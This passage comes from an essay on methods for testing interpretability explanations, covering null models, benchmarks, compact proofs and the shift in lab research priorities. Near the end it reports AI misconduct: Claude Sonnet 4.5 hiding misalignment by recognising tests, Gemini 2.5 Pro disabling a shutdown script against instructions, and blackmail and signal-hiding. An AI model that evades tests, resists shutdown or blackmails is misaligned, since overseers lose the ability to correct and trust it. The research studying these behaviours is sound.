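So the errors refute the claim that the 26 heads are the whole mechanism for choosing a name. They don't show that the computation is dense, because adding a limited set of heads recovers most of the errors. Small circuits can also reproduce errors. In the small docstring model, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of right answers. That model is wrong about a third of the time, so the data for finding the circuit included many more errors.

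### Comparing with a model that has learned nothing

A null model is a comparison case that lacks the thing a researcher claims to have found. If a method gives the same result on the null model, the result is not evidence for the claim.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they gave the trained models random noise in place of each token's embedding.

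A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether tokens in new examples were marked correctly. In the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model, and only the noise control scored near chance. In smaller models, the random copies did worse.

A readable feature is therefore about as likely to appear in a model that has learned nothing as in one that has learned to compute something, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already made up of sparse, recognisable pieces, and that a random network may preserve them.

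One measure did distinguish the trained models from the random copies. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas most features in the random copies responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. An account that relies on learned features should therefore predict which kinds of features a trained model has that a random copy lacks.

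### Networks with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small, so a method whose results differ from the 2022 list of heads could be either wrong or an improvement. Researchers can instead test methods on networks whose circuits are known, such as the compiled ones that *Tracr* (2023) introduced. But these are unlike trained networks, since most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition.

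In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 more realistic networks. They chose an algorithm for each and assigned its steps to particular heads and MLP blocks. During training, they made interchange interventions and penalised the network whenever its answer differed from the algorithm's. This alone would let unassigned parts influence the answer, so they also swapped activations in those parts and penalised any change in the answer.

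On 16 InterpBench networks, ACDC clearly outperformed a method that trains a mask over nodes. Conmy and colleagues had earlier found that the two did about equally well, judging them mostly against circuits found by hand. The new ranking may not carry over to ordinary models, because the InterpBench networks' special training left them with very small gradients, which puts methods that use gradients at a disadvantage. Each network also performs only one small task.

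Researchers can also use networks with known circuits to test a score. In one InterpBench network, Geng and colleagues compared the true circuit with altered versions of the same size. Under zero ablation, the wrong circuit scored better on faithfulness in 72% of comparisons, and the better-scoring circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Under resampling, the wrong circuit scored better in only 1% of comparisons.

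Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks assume each task has one correct circuit, which is what they should be testing. The assumption is roughly true of InterpBench networks because their training suppresses every alternative, although Gupta and colleagues found that some parts outside the circuits still matter under zero ablation. The benchmark can show that a method finds a single circuit when there is one, but not whether ordinary models have one. A benchmark fair to the dense account would also need networks trained to run the same algorithm in two separate sets of parts. A good method should report two circuits in these networks, and nobody knows how often current methods would report only one.

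### A shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, gives every research group the same tasks and the same ablation, so their scores can be compared. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on it. The tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

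For each task, competitors submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the graph. The parts outside a circuit carry values from a prompt with a different right answer. With $m$ as the logit difference between the two answers, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit. One score is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, which rewards circuits that outperform the model. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any difference from the model.

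The choice of score affects which search method does best. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a combination of four methods did best on the first score, with 2.43. Other methods did best on the second score in many cases, so finding the parts that help most is a different task from finding the parts that explain the model.

On the second score, random circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small got 0.75 and the best methods got 0.02. This score is more informative than ordinary faithfulness because everything outside the circuit carries evidence for the wrong name. If several independent circuits normally shared the work, one of them should not be able to outweigh all the others. A score of 0.02 means the gap can be large only for circuits with a few percent of the edges or fewer. This favours the sparse account for IOI, if "sparse" can mean over a thousand edges. The evidence is weaker for harder tasks. No method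 got below 0.18 on difficult science questions in Llama 3.1 8B.

The competition also tested higher-level algorithms by requiring entrants to find where a model stores a given variable. In Llama 3.1 8B, when rotations were used to locate the chosen answer in multiple-choice questions, swapping it had the expected effect 94% of the time on average. For the carry in two-digit addition, the average was 54%, and the best layer reached 65%. This low success rate is further, though not conclusive, evidence that the model doesn't store a carry. Non-linear maps did better than rotations on some other variables, but Arad and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' objection applies to these maps.

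### Compact proofs

Interventions test an explanation of a network on a sample of inputs, while a compact proof uses the explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy across all inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reason in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that someone who understands a network should be able to prove such a guarantee without running the network on every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

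They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
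| Also use the rule that attention grows with the number | 70.2% | 2 million |

The middle proof saves work because the order of the numbers barely matters, and because success on sequences with at most three different numbers guarantees success on related ones. The last proof is much shorter but guarantees less, because it must use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

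*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. One earlier team argued that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Another argued that each neuron sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets, for example by where they send one object. The paper proposes an explanation that combines the two, in which the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors.

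In 100 trained networks, the proof based on cosets never guaranteed more than 0% accuracy. The proof based on the new explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average and took about a third of the time needed to run every input. Its guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the networks where this proof failed visibly departed from the explanation. Among the 55 networks with no such departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

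Interventions had not separated these explanations. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset team's interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be right, and the results still seemed to support it.

A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may be unnecessarily pessimistic. The networks do have the coset structure, even though it does not explain everything they do. The pessimism gets worse in larger models. Unless researchers know how small errors interact, they have to assume that the errors reinforce one another at every layer, and the guarantee soon falls to zero.

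*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to describe many layers. The method gives useful bounds for single MLP layers, but the error terms are still too large for a useful guarantee about a whole language model, even one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. So far, researchers can use compact proofs to choose between explanations of toy networks, but not between accounts of language models.

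### An experiment on IOI

The sparse and dense accounts of IOI are specific enough to test decisively. In the sparse account, one small circuit determines GPT-2 small's answer, whereas Chen and colleagues claim that several circuits with little overlap are active together.

Researchers would use one set of prompts to find five low-overlap circuits. They would then take pairs of new sentences that differ only in who gives the drink, so that the answer is Mary in one and John in the other. One circuit would carry values from the first sentence, and every other edge would carry values from the second. A score *s* would be 1 if the logit difference matched the first sentence's and 0 if it matched the second's. Every part of the model would receive a realistic signal, so backup heads would be unlikely to switch on.

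Two circuits that share no edges should not both be able to pass this test, since each would have to outweigh the other. The researchers would also test all five circuits together, and a random set with as many edges as the five combined.

Before running anything, they would fix the thresholds, and defenders of each account would commit to probabilities. The numbers here are only illustrations.

| Outcome | Sparse | Dense | Conclusion |
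|---|---|---|---|
| At least one circuit has *s* of 0.7 or more | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4:1 for sparse. If several circuits do, test the edges they share |
| No circuit exceeds 0.4, all five together reach 0.7, and the random set stays below 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6:1 for dense |
| All five together stay below 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4:1 for sparse, but the search created these circuits and the real one is still unknown |
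| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2:1 for dense, which settles little |

Researchers would first need to test the experiment on networks where the answer is already known. It should give the first outcome in a network trained to use one circuit, and the second in a network trained to use several in parallel. If it failed either test, they would have to change the design before using it on GPT-2 small.

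## Whether progress needs sharp rival hypotheses

The proposed IOI experiment needs thresholds, written predictions and specially trained control networks before anyone runs it. Few interpretability projects prepare so thoroughly. The argument that more of them should goes like this:

1. Incompatible explanations of the same behaviour pass the usual tests.
2. An account that can absorb any result does not guide research.
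3. When rival accounts commit to different predictions, results add up, because each result counts for some accounts and against others.
4. Researchers should therefore state a strong version of each account and test these versions against one another.

Good evidence shows that incompatible explanations can pass the usual tests. Two different algorithms fitted the tiny exclusive-or network perfectly, and interventions seemed to support the coset explanation on a network where it could not be right. But researchers could respond with stricter tests instead of sharper rival hypotheses. Compact proofs, for instance, distinguished between the explanations of the group-operation networks when interventions had not.

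According to Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. These scores cannot show which explanation is closest to the truth, but testing a prediction on which two explanations disagree can still show which of the two is closer.

### Chamberlin and Platt

The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued for "multiple working hypotheses" in 1890. He worried that people grow attached to the first explanation they think of and collect facts that fit it. Someone who considers several explanations is less likely to favour one. Chamberlin also thought that several could be true together. Old river valleys, glaciers and the bending of the earth's crust all helped form the basins of the Great Lakes, for example. A geologist with a single hypothesis might stop after confirming one of these causes.

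In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt turned this advice into a procedure he called strong inference. A researcher lists the possible explanations, designs an experiment that would rule out at least one whatever the result, runs it, and repeats with those that remain. If each experiment eliminates half the explanations, three experiments reduce eight to one.

Platt believed this method explained why molecular biology was advancing faster than other fields. His evidence was mainly a collection of successes, which cannot show whether molecular biologists had a better method or easier questions. The method also works best when only one explanation can be true, whereas Chamberlin expected several causes to act together.

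### A framework for interpretability

Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, make a similar demand of research on neural networks. They start from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that confirming evidence means little unless someone has seriously tried to refute the hypothesis. They describe five obstacles: hypotheses too vague to refute, seductive visualizations, unverified methods, too little measurement, and too few studies of whether explanations help people.

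Their main cautionary example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that many methods produced nearly the same map after the network's weights had been replaced with random ones, so a map that highlights a cat's ears may not explain why the network classified the image as a cat. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. In one experiment, seeing the maps did not help people predict what a network would do, and in another it helped only slightly.

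Morcos and Leavitt recommend that researchers make predictions about causes, use numerical measures with a baseline, and be more suspicious of a picture the more intuitive it feels. They also recommend checking that methods meant to inform people do so. They illustrate the first recommendation by improving, in stages, a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to a particular feature, such as curves.

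| Strength | Hypothesis | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to count against it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons | Such neurons could exist without mattering, and there is no baseline for how many to expect |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | It names no rival |
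| Strong | Ablating curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a combined direction for curves should do more damage | Removing a combined direction may do more damage simply because it removes more activity |

Morcos and Leavitt do not raise the last problem, but researchers could control for it by removing random directions that carry as much activity. Even a hypothesis built to be strong therefore depends on an auxiliary assumption, as the Duhem problem implies.

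### Ideas that no result can refute

Researchers want an account to give them ideas for experiments and a reason to abandon it if it is wrong. An account that fits any result may still give them plenty of ideas. The LessWrong author who declined to put limits on the heuristics account valued it for the ideas it gave.

Some discoveries also come before any hypothesis. Gurnee and colleagues found the character-counting curve through features that nobody had specified in advance. A 2024 essay by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* discusses why qualitative work may be more central to interpretability than to other fields. Saliency maps show the danger of relying on observation alone, but the remedy was a comparison with a random network, which requires no rival theory.

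The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos doubted that scientists should abandon a theory as soon as a prediction fails. In Kuhn's account, researchers usually work within a shared framework and treat failures as puzzles to solve. Lakatos thought a young research programme needs time before anyone compares it with an established one. He also thought researchers could reasonably protect a central idea by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes led to new predictions and some of those succeeded. The IOI team's response to its failed knockout, which led it to the backup heads, fits this description.

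An account that no result could refute can guide research, but it gives researchers no reason to stop. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping for a readable description of any activation. The team measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be, so better scores hardly helped the team decide whether the approach would work.

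The team learned more from a more specific prediction, that a classifier built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one. This was mostly false, and SAEs also did poorly at tasks such as making a model forget information. They were still good for finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team concluded that SAEs did not justify the field's level of investment and cut back its own work on them.

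Nanda and colleagues now recommend a fixed period of free exploration, followed by a prediction that could fail. They aim for two weeks in their own team, but say the best length varies. A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey has worked more loosely. In one project that Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two studying what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. Only then could they ask testable questions, such as whether holding the activations high in that direction makes the model harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues think this freedom suits a team with good judgement and early access to new models better than most researchers.

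In both approaches, researchers explore first and form a sharp hypothesis later. This supports a weaker form of the second premise, in which researchers can begin with a vague account but should make it refutable before working on it for years.

### Refuting a version that nobody holds

A strong version of an account may be easy to refute because it is a poor version. Hardly anyone believes that every task has exactly one small circuit that shares no parts with other circuits, so refuting that claim would teach researchers little.

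Leavitt and Morcos's own experiments show how this can happen. Ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned to rely on it, so it cannot show whether the network could have learned its task without neurons that respond selectively to particular classes of image. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty that discouraged this selectivity. These networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better.

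This is strong evidence that networks do not need class-selective neurons. Morcos and Leavitt concluded more broadly that researchers should focus on properties spread across many neurons. But a neuron can have one main function without favouring a class, as a detector of V shapes does, so the experiment is barely relevant to the bold claim Nick Cammarata made about neurons in 2026.

How much a refutation teaches depends on how much of the account's credibility rested on the refuted version. Suppose someone gives account *A* and its rival *B* a probability of 0.5 each, and *s* is the share of *A*'s probability that belongs to its strong version. If an experiment rules out that version and does not otherwise affect the odds, then

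$$P(A \mid \text{refutation}) = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If an account *A* has a probability of 50% and its strong version holds 80% of that probability, refuting the strong version lowers *A* to about 17%. If the strong version holds only 10%, *A* falls to about 47%. Researchers should therefore ask an account's defenders to write a strong version they would bet on.

Rival hypotheses may also be compatible. The heuristics and trigonometric accounts of addition probably describe some of the same neurons, so an experiment designed to eliminate one of them would force a false choice. It would be more useful for each side to predict how much of the model's accuracy depends on coordination between neurons with the same period.

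The work on group-operation networks best supports the third premise, because the conflict between two published explanations helped a third team find a better one. Without that conflict, the earlier papers might have remained separate case studies. However, these were toy networks, and no dispute about a language model has yet been resolved as clearly.

Cammarata's bold claim offers more mixed evidence. Researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic published tests of neurons within weeks, but other people drew conclusions far beyond the evidence just as quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* records, for example, suggestions that interpretability was nearly solved.

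### Whether the mechanism matters

Nanda and colleagues accept that hypotheses should be falsifiable, but they object to which hypotheses researchers choose. They want interpretability researchers to start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then find a "proxy task", a version of the problem they can measure on current models. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its chain of thought.

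Their leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. While the model ran, Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The team did not need to know which heads or neurons recognise a test. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

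Another example resembles strong inference but doesn't involve looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test environment that would shut it down partway through. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Two possible explanations were self-preservation and confusion about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. The model's chain of thought suggested confusion. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This result clearly favours confusion, although a weak drive for self-preservation might also give way to a firm order.

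On this view, settling the IOI dispute may not be worth the effort. Nanda and colleagues consider GPT-2 small so different from current models that findings about it may not generalise, and they hold projects that study it to a higher standard. The experiment could still be valuable as a test of methods, since they think most of the useful interpretability results on current models concern methods rather than individual mechanisms.

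They also prefer evidence that does not depend on interpretability's own concepts. For example, they consider "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than a claim that a feature matters and has a suitable label. This advice would also help people test rival accounts, because those who disagree about how to divide a model into parts can still agree on whether it blackmailed someone.

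But usefulness is a poor test of which account is true, because subtracting a direction could work whether the model recognises tests with a small circuit, with many redundant parts or by its position on a curve. The mechanism may still matter. In the audit, Lindsey's team found several directions whose removal stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it resort to blackmail. To decide which removal reveals the model's real tendencies, researchers need to know what else each one changes.

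*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability by such tasks favours any method that outperforms those that ignore the model's internals, even if it produces no understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Others replied that most progress is incremental. Neither argument shows what an interpretability team should do with a limited budget, but both sides could accept that some teams should pursue each approach.

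### The case for full reverse engineering

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work, because behaviour alone may not distinguish a model that is scheming from one that is not. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, whereas a programmer who prints out a few values has to guess at the fault. Understanding should also stay useful for longer, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when a new kind of model will break it.

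Gao also denies that the field lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values simulated from its description, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. The strongest of these tests are still out of reach, so progress means passing increasingly strict ones. Gao thinks researchers have little incentive to do this, because a more rigorous result often looks no more impressive than an older, weaker one.

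As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 2022 IOI circuit with circuits from OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The IOI circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. They also pass a somewhat stricter test, which sets everything outside the circuit to its average over the whole training distribution, not just over prompts for the task.

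The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI trained these models to have simple circuits. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the techniques could extend to existing models. Gao also says randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether full understanding is possible, since a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, the commenter argued, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter also asked how the research would differ from pragmatic interpretability if it aimed only to be more reliable than simpler methods. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers this kind of doubt by pointing out that biologists are not discouraged from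 studying systems that people did not design. But biologists make progress without understanding every molecule in a cell, so the analogy supports ambitious research better than it supports the goal of complete understanding.

Another commenter made a better argument for the difference. If developers use a warning signal from inside a model to guide training, the model may learn to hide the signal. Someone who understands what causes the problem might be able to remove the cause instead.

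Gao's position only partly supports the case for rival hypotheses. Gao calls for stricter tests of each explanation, but treats sparse circuits, attribution graphs and the geometry of belief states as promising approaches, not as competitors. This makes sense while researchers are developing tools. It becomes a problem if two approaches explain the same behaviour differently and nobody has to account for the difference.

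### What the laboratories have changed

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that over the previous year it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to the pragmatic approach. One reason was that newer models showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception and awareness of tests, and existing techniques worked poorly on their long chains of thought. The other was that the team was disappointed with progress towards full reverse engineering, both its own and other people's. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

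Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. Over the previous year, it had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

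Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may therefore need to inspect activations to catch problems that no longer appear in the written reasoning. The team also investigates what models were "thinking" during incidents such as attacks on real computer systems.

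The newer work still involves finding out what a model represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, the tool behind the workspace account. The original lens averages over many token positions, some of which add mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but it doesn't trace the circuit that produced them.

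Other groups have kept the ambitious aim. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, though the company has a commercial interest in rejecting it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership in 2026, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

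Anthropic's stated reasons are evidence that its aim changed. If more of a model's reasoning were hidden, monitoring would be urgent whether or not the model computes with small circuits, so someone who believes in circuits could have made the same decision. The interest in other levels of description suggests that full decomposition was not producing results fast enough, but the cause could be the tools, the size of the models or the deadline.

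DeepMind's decision reflects both a change of aim and evidence about models. Nanda and colleagues cite superposition across layers, SAE errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair, which makes ablations hard to interpret. Self-repair counts against the claim that a circuit's parts are individually necessary, and all three count against the hope in *Zoom In* that people can rigorously understand circuits. They don't show that small circuits are absent. Nanda and colleagues say that ambitious reverse engineering might still succeed with more time and investment, and that they don't want everyone to stop.

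Someone who has already taken these findings into account should not lower their confidence in circuits again because a respected team at DeepMind changed direction. The findings are the evidence, and the decision mostly reflects how the team weighed them against its other priorities. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire likewise does not confirm the neuron account.
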